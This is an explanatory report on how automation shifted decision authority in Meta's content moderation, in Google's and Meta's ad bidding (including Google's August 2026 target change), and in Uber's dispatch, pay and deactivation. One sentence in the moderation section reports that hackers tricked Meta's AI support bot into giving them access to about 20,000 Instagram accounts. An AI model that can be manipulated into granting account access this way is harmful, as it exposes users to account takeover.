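On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published accounts from Meta employees, who described the automation of moderation as rushed and damaging. One called it "really a mess", according to Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). Employees said the systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and wrongly took down posts. One had repeatedly tried to contact teams about a problem and found that the teams no longer existed.

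Staff also described "skeleton teams", but summaries of the article disagree about how small these were. Dupré writes that some teams had two-thirds or half of their former staff, whereas *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary from the news site bdnews24, reports that some teams lost half or two-thirds. For a team of 30, the two-thirds figure would leave 20 people in Dupré's account and 10 in bdnews24's.

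The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that an insider made similar complaints to the Financial Times in June, saying that the models still removed or hid harmless content and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Other internal critics said Meta lacked adequate measures of how well the models performed, which the company disputes.

Employees can establish details that an average cannot, such as which teams closed and what kinds of post the models misread, but not how common the errors are. People usually hear about the decisions that went wrong, and staff who have just seen colleagues lose their jobs have reason to be critical. Their accounts are still informative because several people describe the same failures, in the areas that Meta's averages leave out. Both sides could be right, because the models may make fewer mistakes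 in total but more in Turkish satire or Brazilian politics.

Counts by outside groups include only the cases those groups learn about. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, an increase from about 18 a month to 110. Some of that increase may have come from the group becoming better known. Several hundred accounts are also too few to affect a worldwide precision figure, so the count could reveal a serious problem for one community that Meta's statistics would miss. Some employees suggested that opaque AI systems could obscure contentious decisions. Meta denies that it enforces its rules based on political affiliation.

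### Appeals with fewer people to hear them

A wrongful removal matters less if the user can get it reversed quickly. Meta still allows appeals and promises that people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. In its March announcements, it makes no such promise for appeals about a single post. If a user appeals over the ski pass, a second model might review the first model's decision.

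An AI assistant can now explain why a post was removed, list the options for appeal and track a case, usually answering in under five seconds. Meta has evidence that AI can help people solve their problems. Its *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada rose by more than 30%, in relative terms, during 2025. However, Hutchinson reports that in 2026 hackers broke into about 20,000 Instagram accounts by tricking the company's AI support bot into giving them access.

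Employees told the Guardian that users now find it harder to get a bad decision corrected. One said that even people who know somebody at Meta struggle to reach anyone who can help, especially in highly nuanced cases. These accounts also describe a loss of authority inside the company. Employees who once knew which team could restore a post may still notice a mistake, but they have nobody to send it to. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they have the knowledge for effective oversight but lack the causal power.

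European law may restore some of users' power over moderation. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta to make it easier to report illegal content and to challenge moderation decisions. The company has four months to comply, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Users will reach the reporting tool within two clicks, down from between 11 and 20. An easier form will bring in more complaints, and Meta will then need more people or more software to read them.

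### How much authority the contract reviewers had

Contract reviewers arguably had almost no authority to lose, because they worked from a detailed rulebook. A former Facebook moderator said that moderators must watch a disturbing video to the end and "determine exactly where a policy is violated", according to *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from Australia's RMIT University. Reviewers had to apply rules even if they thought them foolish, and Meta checked samples of their decisions.

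For most posts, a reviewer seems to have had as little discretion as a floor broker whose order specified the share, the amount and the price. Reviewers still had discretion where the rulebook was unclear. If it did not say what to do about snowflakes, whoever reviewed the post effectively made the rule for that seller. Thousands of reviewers making such choices had some influence together, but none of them could set a policy, and they could not coordinate.

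The moderators mainly lost paid work, and that work was often harmful. According to RMIT, doctors diagnosed 140 former moderators at one consultancy with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Having machines watch harmful videos is a benefit, but it does little to help former moderators who need the income.

Executives kept the power to redirect the whole system. Zuckerberg used it in January 2025 to change the rules and in May 2026 to cancel a round of layoffs overnight. Language models may strengthen that power. Thousands of reviewers once had to learn a new hate speech policy, and some would have kept applying the old one out of habit or conviction. Staff can now change a prompt and apply the new wording everywhere within hours. According to heise online, Meta also told employees to switch from Google's Gemini models to its own Muse Spark, a single instruction that changed which model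 handled a large part of its moderation.

Central control also has limits. The models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions, so they may keep applying an old interpretation after the written rule has changed. A fault in a central system also spreads further than a reviewer's misreading of a rule, which affects only that reviewer's queue. A bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals worldwide. Meta noticed and disclosed that error, but an error confined to one dialect would be much harder to notice from headquarters.

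### What reviewers' disagreements could tell rule-writers

The main argument against treating the reviewers as interchangeable with software is that they also supplied information about the rules. If two careful reviewers read the same rule and reach opposite verdicts, the rule may be unclear. Policy staff also learn about cases they had not foreseen when many reviewers send the same kind of post to a supervisor.

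Suppose each reviewer independently has a probability p of judging that a post breaks the rules. Two reviewers will disagree with probability

2 × p × (1 − p)

For an obvious drug advertisement, p might be 0.98, so they disagree about 4% of the time. For the snowflake, p might be 0.6, so they disagree 48% of the time. If the disagreement rate for winter posts jumps from 4% to 48%, policy staff have good reason to look at them. A single model with a fixed prompt will usually give the same verdict twice, so its disagreement rate will be close to zero for both posts and won't show that the snowflake is harder to judge.

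Engineers can recover some of this signal by running two different models and comparing the verdicts, or by having a model pass uncertain posts to a person. But models trained on the same past decisions may give the same verdict because they make the same mistakes. Meta still has people label samples for its precision figure, and their disagreements could be just as useful to policy staff.

Random samples cover posts that no reviewer would have thought to escalate, but they are poor at catching rare problems. Suppose Meta removes a billion items in a quarter, including 10,000 removed wrongly because it misread one regional expression. A random sample of 10,000 removals would have only about a 10% chance of including any of these mistakes. Reviewers did not see every removal either, but someone who worked in that language every day might have recognized the expression the first time it came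 up.

There is little direct evidence of how much Meta's policy staff relied on such reports. The best-documented case went through the Oversight Board instead. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a video of President Biden, edited to make an innocent moment with his granddaughter look inappropriate. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* recounts that an automated system dismissed a report about the video and a human reviewer upheld the dismissal before the case went to the board. The board agreed that the video was allowed, because the rule covered only media altered with AI, but recommended that Meta label misleading altered media rather than remove it.

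The reviewer in that case applied the rule correctly, and the appeal exposed the rule's weakness. This suggests that rule-writers could lose many first-line reviewers and still learn from individual cases, as long as users can appeal and someone with influence over policy reads the appeals. It also makes the employees' complaints about appeals more serious than their complaints about single errors. Meta can reverse a wrongful removal once it knows about it, but if appeals fail and the responsible team has closed, policy staff may never learn that a rule they still have formal authority to rewrite needs changing.

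Language also changes, and a model that learned from reviewers' decisions in 2025 will eventually need new examples. Meta described Project OT partly as an effort to move staff into priority areas such as producing training data. People who label posts as training data do much of what reviewers did, and they will come across the same unclear rules. They could report these problems to the policy team if Meta asks them for more than a label.

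## Advertising campaigns run by Google's and Meta's software

Google's and Meta's advertising software makes many decisions that customers used to make, whereas Meta's automated content moderation took over decisions that already belonged to the company. Twenty years ago, a shop advertising on Google chose the search terms, wrote the text and set the most it would pay for a click. Google's software now makes most of these choices for many advertisers, and Meta's does much the same on Facebook and Instagram. The shop still sets a budget and a goal, but in August 2026 Google changed how its software acts on one of the most common goals, without changing the numbers advertisers had entered.

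### From a bid to an ad

When someone searches Google for running shoes, Google holds an auction for the ad spaces on the results page. Most search advertisers pay only if the person clicks, so Google considers both the bid and how likely a click is. Leaving out other factors, such as the quality of the page behind the ad, it ranks each ad by

score = bid per click × predicted chance of a click

Suppose shop A bids $1.00 and Google predicts that 5% of people will click its ad, while shop B bids $1.50 for an ad with a predicted 3%. Multiplying each bid by its prediction gives A a score of 5 cents and B a score of 4.5 cents, so A wins with the lower bid. A pays $0.90, just enough to keep its place, because 5% of $0.90 is 4.5 cents. Meta's auction also combines a bid with a prediction, usually of whether the viewer will do what the advertiser wants, and adds an estimate of the ad's quality.

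Shops care about sales more than clicks. A common measure is return on ad spend, or ROAS:

ROAS = value of sales from the ads ÷ cost of the ads

In Google's *About Target ROAS bidding*, a shoe store wants $5 of sales for every $1 it spends, so it sets a target of 500%. Google's software then predicts the value of each potential click and bids accordingly. In a simplified form,

bid = predicted chance of a sale × value of the sale ÷ target ROAS

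A click with a 2% chance of leading to a $100 sale is worth $2 in expected sales. With a target return on ad spend of 500%, the software would bid $0.40, and with a target of 200% it would bid $1.00. The actual system bids to meet the target on average, so individual sales can return more or less. Advertisers who value all sales or sign-ups equally can instead set a target cost per action (CPA).

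The software bases its predictions on the sales that advertisers report, so advertisers retain some influence even when they no longer place bids. For example, a shop that counts refunded orders as sales will train the software to find customers who return things.

### What advertisers used to set by hand

In a conventional search campaign, the buyer listed keywords and set a maximum bid for each. Google automates parts of this work with two products. AI Max is a set of features that an advertiser can switch on inside a search campaign, while Performance Max replaces separate campaigns for search, video and other channels with a single one. According to *Explaining Performance Max* (Rijo, 2026), the advertiser supplies a budget, a goal, creative material and hints about likely customers. Meta sells comparable automated campaigns under the name Advantage+.

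| Choice | Conventional search campaign | AI Max | Performance Max | Advantage+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget and goal | Advertiser | Advertiser | Advertiser | Advertiser |
| Searches that trigger the ad | Advertiser's keywords | Keywords, plus searches the software finds | Software, guided by themes and blocked keywords | Not applicable |
| Bid | Advertiser | Usually software | Software | Software |
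| Placement | Google's results pages, with other sites optional | As before | Software, across Google's services and other sites | Software, across Meta's services and other apps |
| Audience | Advertiser | Mostly as before | Software, guided by hints | Software, within limits such as country and minimum age |
| Text and landing page | Advertiser | Software can write text and choose the page | Software can add text and video and choose the page | Advertiser supplies material, which software can vary |

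Meta intends to automate more of the work. In May 2025 Zuckerberg told the newsletter Stratechery that a business would eventually only need to state its objective and what it was willing to pay, without supplying any creative material or choosing an audience.

Some older controls remain on the screen but do nothing. For example, an advertiser could once tell Google to bid 20% less in the evening. Under Target ROAS, the software ignores such adjustments, except for an instruction to exclude a type of device. Google tells advertisers on its help page that they need not remove the old settings because "they just won't be used". An owner who hasn't read that page could go on believing that the evening reduction still applies.

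### Upgrades by default and controls returned

In April 2026 Google announced that it would move some search campaigns to AI Max automatically. *We're upgrading Dynamic Search Ads to AI Max* (Ervin, 2026) named three older features whose users would move in September. After complaints that advertisers needed more time, Google postponed the move for Dynamic Search Ads users to February 2027 but kept the September date for the other two groups.

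One of those groups used automatically created assets, a feature that writes extra ad text. For these campaigns, the upgrade switches on text customization, which does the same job, and search term matching, which finds searches beyond the advertiser's keywords. A company that had let software write some of its ads would therefore also have software choosing some of its audience, unless somebody intervened. PPC Land, an advertising news site, reports that advertisers could avoid the automatic upgrade by turning off the older feature or by turning on AI Max themselves. They can also switch off search term matching afterwards. Advertisers can therefore override the change but don't have to approve it first, so an account that nobody checks will move to the new system.

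Google has also given controls back to advertisers, particularly in Performance Max. According to PPC Land, advertisers could not exclude searches for their own brands from these campaigns until 2023, after retailers had spent millions bidding on their own trademarks. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Google Ads Performance Max Features* (2025) reports that in January 2025 Google began letting all advertisers block keywords for a whole campaign. Google's *About the channel performance report for Performance Max* describes a report that separates results by channel, such as YouTube or Gmail, for dates after 6 June 2025.

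In October 2026 Google added channel caps, which let an advertiser mark a channel as low priority and limit it to a percentage of the daily budget. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google Ads lets PMax advertisers set Search partner spend to 0%* that Google enforces the cap only on a "best effort" basis. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Google Ads gives marketers a way to limit spending on secondary channels* that the caps were still rolling out in December.

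In Performance Max, the caps apply to search partners and the Display Network, which place ads largely on other companies' sites. Google's own services, including Search, YouTube and Gmail, share a single setting. A shop can use the new control to keep its money away from a partner's site, which is a meaningful improvement for advertisers who had complained about unsuitable sites. But it cannot use the control to change how Google divides its money among Google's own services, for example by favoring Search over YouTube.

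### Google's bidding change of 17 August 2026

The most disputed change of the year affected advertisers who had set both a target and a budget too small to buy all the clicks that met it. Google labels such campaigns "limited by budget", and they had often beaten their targets. *The 2026 Q4 Playbook*, a webinar by smec, which manages Google campaigns for retailers, says that a substantial share of the thousands of campaigns smec could see were beating their targets for return on ad spend (ROAS).

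They did so because the software lowered its bids to avoid running out of money, and so bought mostly cheap clicks. Vallaeys, in *Google Is Making Smart Bidding More Obedient*, explains this with a model from a survey by Google researchers. In a notation suited to ROAS, the model's bid is

bid = v × (1 + t) ÷ (T × t + b)

Here v is the expected sales value of the click and T is the target ROAS, written as 2 for 200%. The other two numbers measure pressure: b is higher when the budget is tighter, and t is higher when the campaign is struggling to meet its target. If a campaign runs out of money while comfortably beating its target, t is zero and the formula becomes

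bid = v ÷ b

The budget determined the bids, and the target, T, acted as a minimum. The owner could have raised the target from 200% to 300% without changing any bid, as long as the campaign was earning more than 300%.

Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* states that from 17 August, campaigns limited by budget would "more consistently perform toward your bid target". In Google's example, a campaign with a target of $10 per action that had been paying $5 would pay closer to $10. The owner could keep the old performance by lowering the target to $5. The change covered Search, Shopping, Performance Max, Demand Gen and Travel campaigns. Hotel and Display campaigns already worked this way.

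Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* adds that the auction would stay the same, that Google would not edit anyone's target or budget, and that the change would not directly increase spending. It also says campaigns not limited by budget would behave as before. Google has not published how the new bidding works, so the formula explains why the target had been inactive but not how Google made it active.

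Rijo (2026), in *Google optimises its own revenue. Advertisers have to optimise theirs*, describes the equivalent case for return on ad spend (ROAS). A campaign had a target of 200% but had been earning about 400%. Suppose its budget is $1,000 a day and the shop keeps half of each sale after paying for the goods. The shop then breaks even on its advertising at 200%, so that is a natural minimum to enter. The following results assume the campaign moves all the way to its target.

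| | Daily spend | Daily sales | ROAS | Profit after ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $1,000 | $4,000 | 400% | $1,000 |
| After, with nothing altered | $1,000 | $2,000 | 200% | $0 |
| After, with the budget doubled | $2,000 | $4,000 | 200% | $0 |
| After, with the target raised to 400% | About $1,000 | About $4,000 | 400% | About $1,000 |

If the owner keeps the budget at $1,000, the shop loses half its sales. If the owner then doubles the budget, the additional $1,000 brings in $2,000 of sales, which looks like a 200% return. But the shop is now paying $2,000 for sales that cost $1,000 before August, so the extra spending has added no sales compared with then.

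The typical effect was smaller. In smec's data, the median budget-limited campaign had been beating its ROAS target by about a fifth, but three weeks after the change that surplus had almost disappeared, according to *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds* (Rijo, 2026). For a campaign with a 200% target and a $1,000 budget, losing a 20% surplus would cut sales from $2,400 to $2,000, or by 17%. Google had promised a gradual adjustment, and smec's hosts thought this was much faster than that.

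The surplus could disappear without sales falling by that much. An owner who followed Google's advice and raised the target from 200% to 240% would also have no surplus left, even if the campaign performed as well as before. Click prices are better evidence that bidding changed. *Data On Google Ads August 17 Bidding Update* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces smec's finding that click prices rose for campaigns limited by budget and diverged from those of other campaigns. At one British homeware retailer, the price rose from about 17p to 27p in a week, so a £100 budget would buy about 370 clicks instead of 588. This is only one retailer, and more expensive clicks may lead to more sales, but the increase is consistent with what Google had announced.

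### Whether the software obeyed or overruled the advertiser

Google defends the change by saying that it made the software follow instructions. Its help page defines the target as the average return "you'd like to get", not a minimum. The old behavior also made planning hard. Search Engine Journal's *Google Clarifies Smart Bidding Update After Advertiser Concerns* (2026) quotes a marketer's example of a campaign with a target of $12 per action that was paying only $8. If its owner doubled the budget, the cost might jump to $16. A target that means the same thing at every budget would spare the owner that surprise, which Vallaeys considers a real benefit.

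Critics replied that advertisers had deliberately set small budgets so that the software would choose only the best opportunities. A limited budget combined with a loose target meant "buy the best $1,000 of clicks, and stop if even those earn less than 200%". Vallaeys calls this dual control, and says advertisers have lost it even if Google never intended the target to work that way.

The alternatives do not fully replace it. Raising the target to 400% preserves the old result only while 400% remains the best available return. If demand improves and the same budget could earn 450%, the software may deliver only 400%. If demand weakens and the best return is 350%, part of the budget may go unspent, even though the owner would have accepted 350%. The owner could keep changing the target, but somebody now has to watch the market and decide when to change it. *Google Ads PM says target or budget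 changes cause no learning period* (Rijo, 2026) reports a Google product manager's statement that bids on steady campaigns respond in proportion to such changes.

Google also offers a strategy called "maximize conversion value", which tries to get the most sales from a fixed budget. This comes close to the old behavior in good times, but it has no minimum return, so in a bad week it would still try to spend the full $1,000.

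Advertisers can still change the target, and it now influences more of their bids than before. But Google took the power to decide what an existing target meant. It applied the new meaning to campaigns already running and treated an advertiser's silence as agreement. If a bank reinterpreted a customer's standing order this way, the customer would have good reason to complain, even though the bank had followed the order's wording.

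Google disclosed the change on 15 June, sent emails on 2 July, and opened a tool for adjusting targets four days later. The tool does not recommend a target for campaigns with fewer than seven conversions, because their results are hard to predict. Those campaigns often belong to small businesses, which are less likely to employ someone who reads Google's emails carefully. An agency with a specialist could protect its clients in an afternoon, but a florist who set up a campaign two years ago may have noticed only that orders were down.

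The change also does nothing for advertisers who are paying more than their targets. A podcast host asked Ginny Marvin, Google's liaison to advertisers, whether it would help a campaign with a target of $100 that was paying $125, and she said it would not. This may be unavoidable, since no software can make customers buy, but it means that the main effect of following targets more literally is that advertisers lose results that were better than their targets.

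### When the seller also does the bidding

Google's software decides how much advertisers bid for clicks, and Google earns money when they pay. Aghion and Tirole's model fits advertising better than it fits most other uses of software, because the agent in the model, like Google, has interests of his own.

The conflict is less direct than it looks in the August case, because a campaign that spends its full $1,000 budget pays Google $1,000 whether it gets 1,000 clicks or 500. Google could still gain if some owners raise their budgets to recover lost sales, or if campaigns with money to spare buy the cheap clicks that others no longer win; smec says such clicks did become available. Those buyers also benefit, so the change may have moved value from one group of advertisers to another as much as to Google. The available figures do not show whether Google's revenue rose as a result.

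American courts have found that Google used its position to raise advertising prices in other ways. In August 2024, in *United States v. Google*, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had a monopoly in search text advertising and could raise prices without meaningful constraint from competitors. His findings described ways of adjusting the auction, including squashing, which raises the runner-up's predicted chance of a click. In the earlier example, if Google increased shop B's prediction from 3% to 3.3%, B's score would rise to 4.95 cents and shop A would pay $0.99 instead of $0.90, though neither shop had changed its bid.

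In his September 2025 decision on remedies, Mehta required Google to disclose material changes to its search ad auctions. He declined to make it restore an option that would show ads only for the exact keywords an advertiser had chosen, or to make it share more detailed data about searches. Google describes the August 2026 change as a change to bidding, not to the auction. Because Google now runs the auction and also sets many of the bids, a rule about auctions may not cover other changes that affect prices just as much.

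A second American case concerned advertising on other companies' websites. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for publishers' ad-serving tools and for ad exchanges, but she rejected the government's claim about a market for advertisers' buying tools. The two rulings show that Google had the means and the market power to raise prices in ways that advertisers would find hard to detect, though neither found that Google's automated bidding works against the advertisers who use it.

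The best argument in Google's defense is that advertisers adopt automation because it works. No person can assess thousands of auctions a day using the device, location and time of each search. Vallaeys, whose company sells tools for supervising Google campaigns, sees no good reason for people to take back bidding. He wants advertisers to control the objective and check results against their own sales data.

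Google's published numbers are less convincing. Ervin says that campaigns using all of AI Max get 7% more conversions or conversion value on average, at a similar cost or return. But the comparison is with campaigns that use only AI Max's search term matching, so it does not show how either kind would perform against a campaign whose keywords and bids were chosen by a skilled buyer. The figure also comes from Google's internal data and excludes retailers. Even an accurate count of conversions can exaggerate the benefit, because some customers would have bought the shoes without seeing an ad.

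Advertisers could leave if the results were bad enough, and this threat seems to have some influence on Google. The company postponed one of its automatic upgrades after complaints and has restored several controls to Performance Max. PPC Land describes transparency as a "retention product", meaning that Google gives advertisers more information so that they stay.

It is harder for advertisers to leave for a platform that offers more control. Rijo (2026), in *Bid controls shrink as ad measurement breaks*, counts four companies that removed or narrowed controls over maximum prices in the week of Google's change. Microsoft, which runs the main rival search advertising business in America, also has a product called AI Max and turns it on by default for new search campaigns. Advertisers can switch it off, but those who regularly copy their campaigns from Google will copy the AI Max setting too.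 A shoe shop that stops advertising on Google can no longer show ads to people searching there for shoes.

### Jobs in agencies and media buying

Automation has clearly replaced tasks in media buying. For example, nobody needs to set a bid for each of 5,000 keywords if the software doesn't use manual bids. The effect on employment is much less clear, partly because agencies have been shrinking for other reasons.

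WPP, the British advertising group, reported about 104,000 employees in the middle of 2025, down from about 108,000 at the end of 2024. Its revenue was also falling as it lost clients and others cut their spending. In December 2025 the American group Omnicom said it would cut about 4,000 jobs after buying its rival Interpublic. Mergers usually create duplicate finance and management jobs, so many of those cuts might have happened even if every media buyer still set bids by hand. Publicis, a French competitor with access to the same Google and Meta tools, grew its revenue and won large clients in 2025, which makes it hard to attribute the losses at WPP to the tools alone.

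These totals also combine media buyers with designers, copywriters and public relations staff. Some buying has moved from agencies to advertisers, so a buyer who leaves an agency may do the same job at a retailer. Small businesses can now run a campaign without hiring anyone, which may prevent a job from being created, as Cigna's software probably did for doctors. But many of those businesses would never have paid for a media buyer and might not have advertised.

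The remaining buyers' work has shifted toward setting targets, supplying accurate sales data and checking what the platform has done. They do not always follow the software's advice. Rijo cites a survey of 500 marketing professionals in which 91% used AI tools but only 6% acted on the tools' recommendations. Buyers can refuse a recommendation, but the software places bids without their approval. A buyer who disagrees with the bidding can change the target, cap a channel or stop the campaign, but cannot recover money already spent.

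## Ride-hailing: growing employment and automated dispatch

Ride-hailing shows more clearly than advertising that employment can rise while people lose decision authority. The number of drivers has grown for more than a decade, while software has taken over decisions that dispatchers, taxi firms and drivers used to make.

### More drivers, many of them part-time

Uber (2026) reported that 10.2 million drivers and couriers earned over $25 billion on its platform in the second quarter of 2026. The company had counted 3.9 million at the end of 2018. In London, the number of licensed private hire drivers, who include Uber's, rose from about 59,000 in 2010 to about 117,000 in 2017.

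These counts don't show how much work each person does. Uber's figures imply average earnings of about $2,450 for the quarter, or $190 a week, but that average combines full-time drivers with people who deliver a few meals at weekends, across countries with very different wages. Someone who works through two apps can appear in both companies' totals. Many drivers are legally self-employed, which makes them hard to find in official job statistics. Food delivery accounts for part of the growth, and some drivers previously drove taxis.

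So far, the software has taken over dispatchers' tasks, while people still do the driving. Any workers it displaced would therefore have been mostly dispatchers, who are not included in counts of drivers. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities and could eventually displace drivers too.

### One trip, decision by decision

The table compares who makes each decision at a traditional taxi or minicab firm and at Uber when a passenger orders a car across London.

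| Step | Taxi or minicab firm | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Dispatcher by radio, or a driver who saw someone hail | Software |
| Passenger's fare | Public regulator's meter rate, or the minicab firm's quote | Software, trip by trip |
| Driver's pay | Fare, minus a rent or commission known in advance | Software, separately from the fare |
| Accepting the trip | Driver, who might annoy the dispatcher by refusing | Driver, within seconds |
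| Judging the driver | Manager or regulator, after complaints | Passengers, whose ratings the software averages |
| Removing the driver | Manager or licensing authority | Software in some cases until 2022; Uber says its staff now review deactivations |

Uber uses "batched matching", in which software collects ride requests for a short time and then assigns drivers to them together. In a simplified case, driver 1 is two minutes from passenger A and three from passenger B, while driver 2 is four minutes from A and nine from B. If driver 1 goes to A because that car is nearest, the passengers wait 2 + 9 = 11 minutes in total. Swapping the drivers cuts that to 4 + 3 = 7. A good dispatcher might work this out for two cars but could not for hundreds.

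Somebody still has to choose what the software minimizes, and at Uber the company does. The rule in this example is based only on passengers' time, whereas at a taxi rank the next job goes to the driver who has waited longest, which shares the work among drivers.

Pay has changed more than matching. British drivers could once calculate their pay from the fare, because Uber kept a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%:

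driver's pay = 0.75 × passenger's fare

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes the "dynamic pricing" that replaced this formula in London in early 2023. Software now sets the fare and the driver's pay independently, using the route, the time, the chance of a cancellation and factors that Uber does not disclose. One driver received £32 for a trip and learned that the passenger had paid £64. Under the old formula, the driver would have received £48. Uber has since banned drivers from asking passengers about fares, and tells drivers only its average cut for the week. Its chief executive told investors in 2024 that the focus was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behavior.

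Drivers may decline an offer, but some suspect the software then sends them fewer offers. Binns and colleagues found that drivers whose pay held up after the change tended to accept more trips. The difference was small, and it does not show that the software rewarded them for accepting.

In 2015 Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, who helped establish the term "algorithmic management", described drivers using online forums to work out how the software assigned trips. Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark studied Uber drivers for nine months and argued in 2016 that the company controlled them partly by knowing more than they did. At that time, drivers often had to accept a trip before learning its destination. Many now see the destination and their pay before accepting, but no longer see the passenger's fare.

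### Pay after dynamic pricing

Binns and colleagues worked with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that helps drivers use their legal right to obtain their data. They analyzed over 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024, and compared the years before and after dynamic pricing began.

The researchers measured hourly pay in two ways. Uber pays drivers for the time they spend driving to a passenger and carrying one. A British employment tribunal held that working time also includes waiting for a request with the app on, and the Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. The two measures are related:

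pay per hour logged in = pay per hour on a job × share of logged-in time on a job

Dividing one measure by the other therefore roughly shows how busy drivers were. The amounts below are adjusted for inflation but not for the cost of fuel, insurance or the car.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour logged in | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Pay per hour on a job | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
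| Implied share of time on a job | 60% | 53% | −12% |

By this calculation, extra waiting accounts for about four-fifths of the fall in pay per logged-in hour. Growing employment may be part of the cause. Passengers are picked up faster when more drivers are waiting, and Uber does not pay drivers for that time. Drivers can choose when to log in but cannot limit how many others do.

The averages also include newcomers, who earned more than established drivers. Among 114 drivers with data for the full two years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

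Uber's average cut per trip stayed at 25%, as the company had said, although the median rose to 29%. But the company now took a larger percentage of expensive trips. If it takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, the average is still 25%, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50, compared with £12.50 under the old rule of 25% per trip. In the study, what Uber kept for each hour of a driver's work on a trip, before its other costs, rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. The earlier figure comes from January 2020 to February 2022, so the pandemic may have affected it.

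The researchers also tested whether pay had become less predictable. They trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in another, scoring them by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared differences from average pay)

A model scores 1 if its predictions are perfect and below zero if they are worse than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023, which Binns and colleagues take as evidence that drivers' experience had lost its value. This is their least convincing result, because a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 for 2023. Uber had also changed what some of the data fields meant in February 2022, which may have made the predictions less accurate. A model trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 for 2024, so drivers could probably relearn the patterns.

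The drivers in the study were volunteers, who may have been unhappier than most. They made up a tiny fraction of Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers. Passenger demand and the number of drivers changed over the same period, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the pricing software.

In September 2026, drivers began a collective action over how Uber's software sets pay, according to Booth (2026), *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. The summons, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, covers drivers in seven countries and argues that automated pay and dispatch are unlawful. It cites a preliminary estimate by the consultancy Oxera that 66.7% of the British drivers in its data lost income, by an average of £5,337 a year. In the Dutch data, 48% earned less per hour. The claimants commissioned these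 estimates, and no court has ruled on them.

### What drivers gained, and who held power before

Unlike most employees, drivers decide when to work and can stop without asking anyone, and many value this highly. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2019) used Uber's American records to estimate the lowest pay drivers would accept for each hour of work. Drivers' gains above that minimum were more than twice what they would have been under less flexible schedules. One of the researchers worked for Uber, and the data predate the pricing that Binns and colleagues studied, but the result is consistent with the large number of people who drive only a few hours a week.

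Taxi drivers also had bosses. In New York, many leased a licensed cab from its owner for a fixed fee per shift, so they could lose money on a slow night. A 2013 Boston Globe investigation described drivers bribing garage staff to get the keys to a cab. Some drivers may prefer software, which cannot be bribed, to a dispatcher who gives the best jobs to friends.

A taxi driver could calculate the pay for a trip from the meter and argue with a dispatcher who seemed unfair. An Uber driver can refuse a trip but has no comparable way to question the formula behind it. In September 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber's drivers were employees and called the company's use of algorithms a "modern relationship of authority" (Toh, 2021, *Another win for workers*). Uber said it would appeal.

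Companies can also use similar software differently. Binns and colleagues cite an ethnographic study of the delivery app Wolt, whose couriers found its management less harsh than Uber's.

### Who reviewed the deactivations

Deactivation is more serious for a driver than a bad offer, which the driver can decline, because it stops all offers. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports that Uber suspended some French drivers on suspicion of fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare. A closed road could also cause a detour, so it matters whether anyone asked the driver about it.

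The Amsterdam District Court reached different conclusions in two 2021 cases about whether people were meaningfully involved in Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers. In March it accepted that they were. Uber welcomed the ruling and said that a specialist team manually reviewed deactivations, in a statement that DP Tribune reproduces. In April the court ordered Uber to reinstate a different group of drivers whose dismissals it treated as fully automated, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber had not contested that case, so the order is weak evidence of how its reviews worked.

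The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the human reviews more closely in April 2023. Uber said its risk team in Kraków investigated every fraud signal by hand, but the court found that Uber had not shown this to be much more than a "purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber gave no examples or numbers of cases in which the team contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. Turner (2023), a barrister, notes that the ruling overturned the earlier finding about human review.

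The appeal judges put the burden on Uber to show that its staff affected the outcome. A record of how often reviewers spoke to drivers and restored their accounts would have been much better evidence than the existence of a review team. Similar records would also be useful in public offices where caseworkers review computed scores.

In linked rulings, the court also treated ride assignment, pricing, driver ratings and fraud scores as automated decisions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It rejected Uber's use of trade secrecy to withhold relevant explanations, Eurofound reports. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not given two drivers the required explanations and owed €584,000 in penalties, according to their union, the ADCU.

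In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for fully automated decisions made between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, software temporarily deactivated drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the fine was about 46% of the legal maximum. The regulator says the violations have stopped, and Uber has appealed.

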